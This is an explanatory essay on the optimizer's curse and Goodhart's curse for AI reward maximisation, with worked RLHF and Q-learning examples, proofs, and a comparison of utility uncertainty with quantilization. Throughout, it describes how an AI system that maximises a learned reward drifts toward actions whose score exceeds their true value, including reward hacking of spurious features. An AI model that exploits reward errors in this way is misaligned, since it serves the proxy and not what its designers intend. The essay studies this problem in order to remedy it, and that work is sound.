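# Why maximising an estimated reward amplifies its errors, and how utility uncertainty and quantilization compare as remedies

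## Rewards as estimates, and what it means to maximise one

An artificial agent usually ranks its possible actions with a reward function or utility function, a rule that gives each action a score, higher for better. A programmer may write this rule by hand, or a training process may fit it to human judgements, but either way it only approximates what the designer wants. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action tends to choose one whose score is too high, because an error that inflates an action's score also moves it up the ranking. Petroleum engineers described a version of this effect in 1971. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, now consider it a central reason why a powerful agent with a nearly correct goal could still do great harm.

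The true utility V is how good an action really is by the designer's standards. The agent has access only to the proxy U, which is the score it works with. Any difference between U and V is called misspecification. The argmax rule is to take the action with the highest score, written a* = argmax U(a).

### Three possible answers

The economist Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A language model can answer a prompt in three ways. Before optimisation, it gives two of the answers 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. These probabilities are the base distribution, D. V is the probability that an answer is acceptable. The proxy is U = 0.6V + 0.4s, where s is a spurious feature that human raters happened to reward but that has no intrinsic connection to whether an answer is acceptable in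 use.

| Answer | Probability under D | V | s | U | Error (U − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

Argmax selects C, the worst of the three answers, with a V of 0.4. An agent that ignored the proxy and sampled from D would average 0.743. A tester who drew samples from the model would have little reason to distrust the proxy's scores, because they correctly rank A above B, the correlation between U and V across D is about 0.88, and C appears only about once in fifty draws.

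Averaged over D, the proxy understates V by about 0.19. It overstates V for only one answer, but the agent chooses that answer. So knowing that the scores are too low on average does not protect a designer.

If the blend had put a weight of 0.62 on V instead of 0.6, answer A would have scored highest, with 0.634 against 0.628. This change of 0.02 would raise the true value of the chosen action from 0.4 to 0.9. Argmax depends only on the order of the scores, so a tiny error near the top of the ranking can lose as much true value as a large one.

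Gans's example concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a language model towards outputs that people prefer. Training maximises the expected U minus a penalty, λ times the KL divergence from D, which measures how far the model's probability distribution has moved from D. The solution multiplies each answer's probability under D by exp(U/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The model stays close to D when λ is large and approaches argmax as λ shrinks towards zero.

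With the numbers above, this formula gives an average V that first rises as λ falls. It goes from 0.743 to about 0.86 when λ is near 0.035, because probability moves from B to A. Probability then starts shifting to answer C, which has a slight lead in U, and average V drops. It passes 0.743 again when λ is a little above 0.008 and ends at 0.4. Anyone who watched only the early part would conclude that the proxy worked.

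### Estimates and their errors

In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each output a single score. Gans points out that the number of comparisons is finite, so the score is an estimate. It is normally a point estimate, a single best guess at the utility function, which the agent treats as certain. Another batch of comparisons would have produced a somewhat different function, but the agent cannot tell from the score how different.

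Decision analysts, who advise firms on choices such as which project to fund, have long used the same distinction. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, define an option's true value as what an analyst would find given unlimited time, money and computing power. In their example, reproduced in Ben-Haim's (2019) *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, a $50,000 consulting study produces the estimate, while calculating the true value might cost millions. Similarly, V is the verdict the designer would reach on full reflection about each action, a verdict nobody could feasibly reach for every action. Some critics object to the word "true" because such a value depends on one person's preferences and state of information. Smith and Winkler acknowledge this objection in a footnote but keep the word as standard usage. The argument works even if V is subjective, as long as U can differ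 from it.

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero. For an action a chosen before the scores are known, this means E[U(a) | V] = V(a). If we repeated the estimating procedure many times with the true values held fixed, the average score for a would equal its true value. But argmax uses the scores to select an action, and the average error for the selected action is generally positive (the next section gives the proof).

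Misspecification can be random or systematic. Random error makes some scores too high and others too low with no pattern, for example because raters misread an answer or the sample happens to include an odd batch of comparisons. Systematic error follows a pattern, for example because the proxy leaves out a feature or wrongly rewards one. The error in Gans's example is systematic. It equals 0.4(s − V), so it is positive wherever the spurious feature s exceeds true quality V.

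The same three scores could have arisen by chance, if the raters happened to like answer C. A larger, fresh batch of comparisons would then probably put A back on top. Under Gans's assumption, a larger batch would not correct the scores, because the new raters would also reward s. More data of the same sort reduces random error but not systematic error, and a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

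### From oil leases to Goodhart's curse

The history begins with auctions. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), published "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations". According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had once won every lease it bid on at a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the three had the job of preventing a repeat. Walls recounts in *Winner's curse* that they used data from auctions of federal leases in the Gulf of Mexico and found that many winning bids were too high for the leases to pay well.

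In their explanation, several companies estimate the worth of the same tract, and the estimates are correct on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Each company therefore tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued, so its estimates for the tracts it wins prove too high, even if no company bids foolishly. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes this hypothesis in full, tests it with a formal model of bidding, and finds that it holds much more generally than its authors had claimed.

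The effect became known as the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) describes a classroom version in which a teacher fills a jar with coins and auctions it to the students. The average bid will very probably fall well below the value of the coins, because people dislike risk, but the winning bid will very probably exceed it. The table above shows the same pattern, with a proxy that is too low on average but too high for the option chosen.

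Smith and Winkler applied the idea to a decision-maker with no rivals. An analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate, so the alternatives compete with each other much as the oil companies did. Even when every estimate is unbiased, the chosen alternative will on average turn out worse than its estimate. They named this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer’s Curse* cites earlier work, including the 1971 auction paper and a 1974 note by Brown on apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital investment projects. In a blog post also titled *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls publishing an article a year after Smith and Winkler's that covered much of the same ground with similar Bayesian methods. He says it collected three citations in twenty years, which he blames on its dry title.

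Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, then combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law in the Arbital page *Goodhart's Curse*. The economist Charles Goodhart had written in 1975 that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once somebody uses it to control the outcome. The page gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code and so made the number of lines an even worse guide to productivity. Goodhart's curse is the optimizer's curse applied to a proxy for human values. An agent that optimises U will seek out the places where U exceeds V, even without a hostile motive, because upward errors are unusually common where U is very high.

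Yudkowsky's version, Goodhart's curse, extends the older one in two ways. It applies to agents that climb step by step towards higher scores as well as those that compare a list of options, since climbing also searches a space of possibilities and follows the errors upward. It also covers errors in the definition of the goal, whereas the older work dealt with noise in measuring it. His example is a machine that maximises smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles, so the proxy partly tracks the goal. But the highest possible count of smiles comes from covering everything in microscopic smiley faces, which contain no happiness. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

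Scott Garrabrant split the idea into three mechanisms in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* and four in a later taxonomy, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) set out formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In the regressional kind, U equals V plus noise, so selecting for high U also selects for high noise. V then falls short of U, though it is still higher than it would have been without the selection, and only an exact proxy avoids the shortfall. In the extremal kind, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between U and V no longer holds, as when the wind is faster than a gauge can measure. In the causal kind, intervening breaks the link between U and V, as when a teacher raises the measure of learning by altering the grades, which teaches nobody anything. The adversarial kind requires another agent with its own aims, and the stock example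 is the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The optimizer's curse proper is regressional. Gans's answer C fits the extremal kind better, since the proxy ranks the common answers correctly and fails on a rare one. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to the grouping because regressional error does not feel like what the original law was about, and any definition that includes it must be very broad. The objection has some merit as a point about names. However, when an agent applies argmax to a learned score, both regressional and extremal error can be present in the same choice, and the agent cannot tell from the score which one it has found.

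### Two places to intervene

Argmax over a point estimate has two parts, the estimate and the rule of selection, and a designer can change either one.

Under the first remedy, the agent stops treating U as certain. It keeps a probability distribution over the functions that V might be and uses that distribution to score each action. Smith and Winkler's proposal is of this kind. They treat the value estimates as noisy and combine them with prior estimates of what such options are usually worth. *All I know is Goodhart* similarly argues that an AI agent can reduce or remove the Goodhart effect if it uses everything its designers know about their own uncertainty. Yudkowsky replies that somebody still has to define how the agent should treat U as an estimate of V, and that a strong enough search will find the errors in that definition too.

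The other remedy leaves U unchanged and changes how the agent picks an action. A quantilizer, for instance, draws an action at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted base distribution D instead of taking the highest-scoring action. Yudkowsky calls the wider family mild optimization, and he similarly warns that a flawed definition of "mild" may leave a loophole that allows heavy optimisation.

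The two remedies require different knowledge. In Gans's example, uncertainty about the utility function helps only if the agent doubts the credit that U gives for the spurious feature s. If it is sure of that credit, it will choose answer C. Limiting selection works in this example even if the agent has no doubts about s, because C is rare under D. It would stop working if the model had produced answers like C half the time to begin with.

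## How picking the highest estimate selects for error

Estimated scores can be unbiased for every action on a list and still be too high, on average, for the action that argmax picks. The proof, which Ben-Haim restates from Smith and Winkler's paper, needs only two inequalities. In terms of U and V, it is as follows.

Let a* be the action with the highest score U, and let b be the action with the highest true value V. The agent can identify a* but not b.

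1. No action has a higher true value than b, so V(b) ≥ V(a*). Therefore U(a*) − V(a*) ≥ U(a*) − V(b).
2. No action has a higher score than a*, so U(a*) ≥ U(b). Therefore U(a*) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).
3. Together these give U(a*) − V(a*) ≥ U(b) − V(b), whatever the scores happen to be.
4. Now hold the true values fixed and average both sides over all the scores that the estimating procedure could have produced. The action b depends only on the true values, so it is the same action every time. Its score is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages to zero. Hence E[U(a*) − V(a*) | V] ≥ 0.

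The difference U(a*) − V(a*) is the agent's disappointment, the amount by which the value of the action it takes falls short of its score. Unbiasedness ensures that U(b) equals V(b) on average, because which action b is doesn't depend on the scores, but it doesn't ensure this for a*, which depends on the scores and so partly on their errors. The proof does not assume that the errors are normal, independent or equal in size.

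A little rearranging gives more than the theorem. Adding and subtracting the same terms splits the disappointment into three parts:

U(a*) − V(a*) = [V(b) − V(a*)] + [U(a*) − U(b)] + [U(b) − V(b)]

The last part averages to zero. The part V(b) − V(a*) is the loss, the true value the agent gives up by not taking the best action. The part U(a*) − U(b) is the winning score's lead over the score of the truly best action. Neither the loss nor the lead can be negative, so with unbiased scores the expected loss can never exceed the expected disappointment, and the expected disappointment is zero only if the truly best action always gets the top score.

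### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three actions each have a true value of 0, and each score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent gets 0 whichever action it picks, so its expected disappointment is the average of the highest score. All three scores fall below zero one time in eight, so the highest is positive seven times in eight.

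We can calculate the exact average of the highest score from its distribution. The highest score is below x only if all three scores are, which has probability Φ(x)³, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. Differentiating gives the density 3Φ(x)²φ(x), where φ is the normal density, and its mean is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. This mean is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so if that were $2 million, the expected disappointment would be about $1.7 million.

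Expected disappointment grows with the number of options. The table shows it for n actions of equal true value, in standard deviations of the noise, alongside a common approximation.

| Number of options (n) | Expected disappointment | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

Russell and Norvig make the same calculation in their artificial intelligence textbook and get a figure of around two standard deviations for 30 options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reproduces the passage.

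The approximation √(2 ln n) is always too high, though the ratio of the two columns slowly approaches one as n grows. To see why it is an upper bound, let M be the highest error. For any positive number t, exp(tM) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all n actions, and for a standard normal error each term of that sum has mean exp(t²/2). Because the exponential function is convex, exp(t × E[M]) is at most the mean of exp(tM), and therefore at most n·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. Choosing t = √(2 ln n) minimises the right-hand side and gives E[M] ≤ √(2 ln n). This bound holds even if the errors are not independent.

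With normal noise, then, the growth is slow. Going from a thousand options to a million raises the disappointment only by half. (Errors with heavier tails grow much faster.)

Two features of real decisions reduce these figures. The first is that options often share errors. Smith and Winkler describe a firm comparing several ways of developing an oil field, where every estimate relies on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground. If that guess is too high, it raises all the estimates, so picking the highest one does not select for that error. They illustrate this with two options of equal true value, whose scores are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. When the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the winning score is too high by half the fixed amount on average. When the errors always agree, the winning score is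 right on average. When they always disagree, the agent always picks the score that is too high. For normal errors with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the figures in the table shrink by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves them.

The other feature is that some options are truly better than others. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* complained that equal true values are a corner case, and Smith and Winkler call it, in a sense, the worst possible one. So they also worked out the case of three actions with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and the same unit noise. The figures they published in 2006 were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) explain in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that their simulation contained an error, which Tim Nieman, a consultant, had pointed out. Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes still reproduce the old numbers.

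| Gap between true values (Δ) | Disappointment, as published in 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Probability of picking the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The correction weakens the corner-case complaint. Disappointment falls as the gap between neighbouring options widens, but at a gap of one standard deviation it is still 0.54, about two and a half times the published figure. It becomes minor only when the gap reaches roughly two standard deviations.

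### Disappointment and loss

An agent can be disappointed without having made a mistake. In the example with three equally good actions, the expected disappointment is 0.85, but the loss is zero because no other choice would have done better. Subtracting 0.85 from every score would make the forecast right on average but wouldn't change the choice.

Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse makes a naive estimate of what the optimiser will get too optimistic, but doesn't mean that the optimiser decides badly. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* makes a similar objection to writers who treat the curse as a reason not to optimise. The commenter argues that when some options are better than others, the optimiser will be disappointed but will still get better results on average.

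The three actions worth −1, 0 and 1 illustrate this. Argmax picks the best of them 73% of the time, the middle one about 22% and the worst about 5%, so the agent gets 0.68 on average. A random pick would average 0, and a perfect one would get 1. The agent's score for its choice averages 1.22, which is more than any of the actions is worth. Its disappointment is 0.54 and its loss 0.32. An executive who saw many such forecasts fall short might stop trusting the analysts, though she would do worse by choosing at random. Smith and Winkler suggest in *The optimizer’s curse* that the effect may partly explain why decision-makers are sceptical of formal analysis.

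There is a general condition under which argmax makes the best available choice. Suppose that the true values of all the actions come from one normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ (a common prior), and that every score has normal noise of the same standard deviation σ. Among actions with a given score U, the average true value is then

m + k(U − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The fraction k is the same for every action, so ranking the actions by this best guess or by score gives the same order. Argmax therefore picks the action with the highest expected value given the scores, and its only error is to overestimate that value. With ten actions and τ = σ = 1, the top score averages 2.18, while the action that earns it is worth 1.09 on average. The truly best of the ten is worth 1.54 on average, but no one could choose better from the scores alone. Arbital describes this as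 a case where the curse does little harm, because if two quantities are positively correlated and jointly normal, picking the highest value of the one you can see is the best way to get a high value of the other.

This formula also explains how an unbiased procedure can give a score of 2 in this example when the average true value behind that score is 1. "Unbiased" means that the scores average out to the true value when the true value is fixed. The agent instead knows the score and wants to know the true value. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a passage in which Smith and Winkler call this distinction the key issue.

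A wrong forecast can still lead to a wrong choice if the agent compares it with something outside the list. Suppose the agent with ten actions also has a safe alternative worth exactly 1.5. The top score among the ten actions exceeds 1.5 about 79% of the time, and the agent then rejects the safe alternative for an action worth only about 1.23 on average. The condition of equal noise fails here because the safe alternative has no noise.

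### When some estimates are noisier than others

Yudkowsky's example on Arbital shows how bad unequal noise can be. It has ten actions, each with an unbiased score. Five have a true value of 10, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 2. The other five have a true value of −20, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 100.

The highest of the five good scores averages 10 + 1.16 × 2, or about 12.3, and does not vary much. A bad action scores below 12.3 if its error is less than 32.3, or 0.323 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.63. Argmax picks a good action only if all five bad scores fall below that level, which has a probability of 0.63 to the fifth power, or a little under 0.1. So it picks a bad action about 90% of the time, and the average true value of its choice is about 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20, or −17.

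A random pick from the ten actions would average −5, so the agent would do better to ignore its scores. The score of its chosen action averages about 99, so the disappointment is around 116. The loss is around 27.

The number of options matters here in a way it did not with equal noise. With one action of each kind, the bad one wins only 38% of the time and argmax gets about −1.5 on average, which is better than random. With five of each, it gets −17. With fifty of each, a bad action is practically certain to win. As equal numbers of good and bad actions are added, the highest score among the good actions barely rises, while the highest among the bad ones keeps rising. A designer who tested the agent on a short list could reasonably conclude that argmax helps, then see it do worse than random on a long one.

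A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with a game. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labelled with a count. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but the commenter made their labels noisy by adding the roll of one twenty-sided die to the true count and subtracting the roll of another. These labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Argmax selects the box marked 60, so the player gets 45 coins, 15 fewer than the label indicated and 5 fewer than the exact box holds. Five of the nine noisy labels exceed 50, so the player would still have chosen wrongly if the four highest were removed.

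In cases like these, a higher score can indicate a worse action. Suppose we draw one of Yudkowsky's ten actions at random and see only its score. Its expected true value rises with the score up to about 10, then falls sharply. A score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a good action, since good actions nearly always score close to 10 and bad ones rarely do, and the expected true value is about 9.4. A score of 16 is three standard deviations above a good action's expected score, so the action is more likely to be bad, and the expected true value drops to about −9. At a score of 20, the expected true value is very close to −20.

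*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) shows this pattern in a model of human success. In the model, performance depends on ability and luck, and early luck can lead to further success, as when a popular song gets more airplay because it is popular. The strength of this feedback varies more between people than ability does. The top performers therefore tend to be people whose early luck was amplified by strong feedback, and average ability is highest among those slightly below them. Hiring or imitating the most successful performer would be a worse choice than picking someone from this second tier.

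The result depends on how much the reliability of the estimates varies between options. If it varies only slightly, higher scores still indicate higher true value, and argmax remains a sensible rule. For a learned reward model, reliability probably varies a lot. The model was trained on many human judgements of ordinary outputs and few or none of strange ones, so its errors on strange outputs are likely to be larger. An agent that searches widely will find many strange outputs, and these larger errors let some of them get the highest scores.

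### Search without a list of options

A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them a little at a time in whatever direction raises the score fastest, a process called gradient ascent. Most AI systems never list actions and compare their scores, but Yudkowsky extended the curse to gradient ascent as well.

A short calculation shows how the climb picks up error. Write the score as U = V + e, where e is the error, and let each depend on the parameters. The slope of U is the slope of V plus the slope of e, so a step up U moves partly up e. For a small step of size η, the error changes by

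η × (slope of e · slope of V + |slope of e|²)

If the error is unrelated to the true value, the first term averages to zero at a starting point chosen without looking at the errors. The second term is a square, so it is never negative. Every such step therefore raises the error on average. The increase is summed over all the parameters, so a larger network gives the search more directions in which to raise the error.

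Gradient ascent can select for error even when there is no list of options to choose from, as an example with an exact solution shows. Let the true value be V(x) = −x²/2, which is highest at x = 0. Let the score be U(x) = −x²/2 + εx, where ε is a single random number with mean 0 and variance σ². The score is unbiased at every x, but gradient ascent on U settles at x = ε, where U is ε²/2 and V is −ε²/2. On average, the score ends up σ²/2 above the best possible true value, and the true value ends up σ²/2 below it. With d parameters, each with its own independent error, both figures are d times as large. For 100 parameters and a σ of only 0.1, the average score is 0.5 and the average true value is −0.5. Half of the gap between them is a real loss, because the best possible true value is 0.

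Reinforcement learning selects for error in much the same way. An agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward, including actions that were rewarded by luck and actions whose reward was too high because of a flaw in the reward function.

Some reinforcement learning methods add a further effect because they use the maximum of several estimates to compute other estimates. Gelman's version of the curse has the same structure. In his decision tree, chance first places the decision-maker in one of several situations, and she then chooses between two options by their estimated payoffs. If she picks the better-looking option in each situation and averages the estimates for her picks, she will overvalue the tree. If she can also choose whether to enter the tree, she may then enter when she should have stayed out.

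Q-learning, a widely used method that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, constantly has this problem. The agent estimates the total future reward, Q(s, a), from taking action a in state s. After earning a reward r and reaching a new state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ discounts future reward and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. This error, called maximisation bias, inflates the target and passes back to earlier states.

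If a state has ten actions, all worth 0, and their estimates have unit noise, the agent will value the state at 1.54 on average. Given a choice between a certain reward of 1 and moving to this state, with no discount, it will wrongly choose the state 82% of the time. The agent loses nothing when it picks among the ten equal actions, but it does lose one step earlier, when it compares the state's inflated value with an accurate one. With a separate table entry for every action and unlimited visits to each, the noise and the bias eventually disappear, but an agent with limited experience acts on inflated values.

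### What fresh data repairs

In 2010 the computer scientist Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy that uses two sets of estimates, A and B, each learned from separate experience. The agent uses A to choose the action that looks best, then takes that action's value from B. The errors in B did not influence the choice, so B's estimate for the chosen action is as likely to be too low as too high. In his version of Q-learning, the agent keeps two tables, updates one at each step, and uses the other to value the action that the first one favours. Statisticians do the same when they split a sample, using one part to pick a hypothesis and the other to test it.

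In the ten-action state, this double estimator gives the correct value, 0, on average. If both tables have unit noise, the agent wrongly gives up the certain reward 16% of the time instead of 82%. If the two tables must split the original experience, each has more noise and the error rate rises to about 24%.

When the true values differ, the double estimator underestimates the best action's value. With the three actions worth −1, 0 and 1, its estimate averages 0.68, compared with 1.22 for ordinary maximisation. Because 0.68 is the average true value of the actions chosen using A, it is the right forecast for what the agent will get, but it is below the best action's value of 1. Splitting the data also makes the choice worse. If A has only half the observations, its noise rises by a factor of 1.41, and the probability of picking the best action drops from 73% to about 63%.

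Evaluating a choice on fresh data corrects the forecast but doesn't change the choice. When Yudkowsky's agent picks an action with a score of 99 and scores it again, the new score correctly averages about −17 over many such choices, but the agent has still picked a bad action. A single new score may not reveal this, because scores for a bad action have a standard deviation of 100 and come out above 10 about 38% of the time. One commenter on Gelman's post sees the same difficulty in early-stage medical research, where small samples decide which options go forward and the best-looking one is often the most biased. A larger follow-up trial will show that a treatment disappoints, but it won't identify a better treatment that the researchers already dropped.

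If the agent is free to choose again, fresh data can improve the decision as well. If it averages 100 scores for each of the ten actions, the noise falls to a tenth of what it was, and argmax picks a bad action less than 1% of the time. Another option, suggested by a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to scrutinise the apparent winners hardest, trying to prove them wrong, and to penalise whatever uncertainty remains at the final choice. But once the agent uses the new scores to choose, they are no longer fresh, so its forecast for the new winner is again too high, though by less.

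Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated repeated selection among fifty firms, with luck either fixed or redrawn each period. Each firm has high or low skill with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus luck. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. When each firm keeps its first draw of luck, and that luck comes from a distribution with very long tails, the share of skilled firms rises at first and then falls back to near 50%. Firms that have lasted 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have lasted 20. When every firm draws new luck each period, the share of skilled firms keeps rising, even with the same long-tailed distribution. Surviving a hundred rounds with fixed luck amounts to passing a single very demanding test, which firms do mostly through luck. New draws make each round a separate test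 that a skilled firm is more likely to survive.

An error caused by a flaw in the reward function persists when the reward is estimated again. In Gans's example, new raters would also reward the spurious feature s, so van Hasselt's two estimates would both rank answer C first, and the second would appear to confirm the first. To detect this error, a designer needs a measurement of V that does not depend on the raters' liking for s.

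## When optimising harder lowers the true value

An agent optimises harder when it compares more actions or pushes its estimated reward higher. If the errors in the estimate are random, harder optimisation may keep raising the true value or may undo all its earlier gains, depending on how common very large errors are. Systematic errors can push the true value below where it started.

### Normal and exponential error

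Suppose again that U = V + e, where V and the error e are independent and normal with mean 0. Let V have variance 1 and e have variance s². An action with score u has true value v only if its error is u − v, so the density of V given U = u is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(u − v)²/(2s²))

This is a normal curve in v, so its mean is at its peak. At the peak the slope of the exponent is zero, which gives −v + (u − v)/s² = 0 and therefore

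E[V | U = u] = u/(1 + s²)

This is the earlier formula m + k(U − m) with m = 0, τ = 1 and σ = s. With s = 1 and 1,000 options, the winner has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3, so half of its score is error, but selection still raises the true value. With a million options, the winner's true value averages about 3.4. A larger s makes the gains smaller but never reverses them. At s = 3, the winner among 1,000 options scores about 10 and has a true value of about 1.

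El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same model but measure the correlation between U and V among the top fraction α of actions by score. With normal error, this correlation goes to zero as α shrinks, but extremely slowly, roughly as 1/(s√(2 ln(1/α))). They call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law. Selecting harder still raises the average V of the remaining actions without limit. The correlation falls because the remaining scores are nearly equal, so differences in U explain little of the variation in V.

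Exponential error is a borderline case, where optimising harder past a certain point neither raises nor lowers the average true value. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the density of an error x is proportional to exp(−λx) for positive x. An action with score u and true value v has error u − v, so the joint density of u and v is proportional to exp(−λu) exp(λv) wherever u is greater than v. For scores above 1, every v between 0 and 1 is possible and the factor exp(−λu) is the same for all of them, so the distribution of V no longer depends on the score. The average V stops rising at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at 0.58 if the average error is 1, compared with 0.5 for a random pick.

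### Heavy-tailed error

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is symmetric and for which this chance falls roughly as 1/x³. The table compares it with normal error of the same mean (0) and variance (3). V is again normal with variance 1, and both scores are unbiased.

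| Number of options | Winning score, normal error | True value, normal error | Winning score, heavy-tailed error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 6.6 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.62 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 2.43 | 140 | 0.03 |

With ten options, the agent does slightly better under heavy-tailed error than under normally distributed error, because most of the heavy-tailed errors are smaller. With a million options, heavy-tailed error removes nearly all the true value gained by selection.

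A short calculation explains the pattern. Let f be the density of the scores, φ the normal density of V and h the density of the error, so that f(u) is the integral of φ(u − x)h(x) over all errors x. The derivative of φ(u − x) with respect to u is −(u − x)φ(u − x), and u − x is the true value of an action with score u and error x. Therefore

E[V | U = u] = −f′(u)/f(u)

The expected true value at a score u equals the rate at which the logarithm of the score density f falls at u. For normal error, this rate grows in proportion to u, and for exponential error it levels off at λ. For the heavy-tailed error in the table, f falls roughly as 1/u⁴ at high scores, so the rate is about 4/u and shrinks towards zero. With this heavy-tailed error, expected true value peaks at about 1.0 at a score a little above 3, then falls to 0.41 at a score of 10.

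This happens because, far out in a heavy tail, probability falls very slowly. An error above 99 is only about 3% more likely than one above 100, so an extra unit of true value hardly helps an action reach a score of 100. Nearly all the actions that reach it have a huge error and an ordinary true value.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general. They consider an agent that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold t, and they raise t without limit. The average V of the chosen action returns to the average over all actions under the following conditions:

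- V and e are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it.
- The tail of V is much lighter than the tail of e. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ times the chance that V exceeds t, divided by the chance that e exceeds t, goes to zero.

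They also prove that the average V instead grows without bound under two conditions. V must be independent of e, with a finite mean and no upper limit, and the chance that e exceeds t + 1, divided by the chance that it exceeds t, must go to zero as t increases. Normal error satisfies the second condition. For exponential error the ratio is constant, so neither theorem covers it.

The condition on the tail of V matters as much as the condition on the error. Suppose V and e are both heavy-tailed, with the same distribution and a finite mean. By symmetry, each contributes half of any score on average, so E[V | U = u] = u/2, as in the normal case with s = 1. If a few actions are enormously better than the rest, as a few inventions or investments are, an action with a huge score may well have a huge true value.

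"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first theorem, since the agent ends up with an average action rather than a terrible one. That could still be a catastrophe in a setting where an average action is already dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly use the term "strong Goodhart's law" for cases where U and V become negatively correlated among the top scores, which they report for power-law errors with a thicker tail than V's. Further selection then lowers V, but as long as V and e are independent, it only undoes the gains from earlier selection.

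### How hard it is safe to select

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for thick-tailed error. If ρ is the correlation between U and V over all actions, the designer should select at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the actions. With a correlation of 0.9, the narrowest safe selection is about the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

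When the error is normally distributed, this rule is far too cautious. At a correlation of 0.9, the top half of actions has an average V of about 0.7 standard deviations, while the top 1% averages 2.4. A designer who followed the rule would give up most of the available gain. The correlation alone isn't enough to decide how hard to select, because two scores with the same correlation can have very different tails.

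Measuring the tails is difficult because extreme errors are rare. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the language model Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a version of Llama 7B. Starling's rewards for Llama's text were roughly normally distributed. Its rewards for random tokens were harder to classify and included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

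They then searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would have moved the model far from its original behaviour (a KL divergence of about 13) while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. This is some evidence against a heavy tail in these two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and measured U rather than the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that a system that changes its surroundings, such as a recommender that shifts its users' preferences, may produce heavy-tailed errors in use that tests on fixed data would miss.

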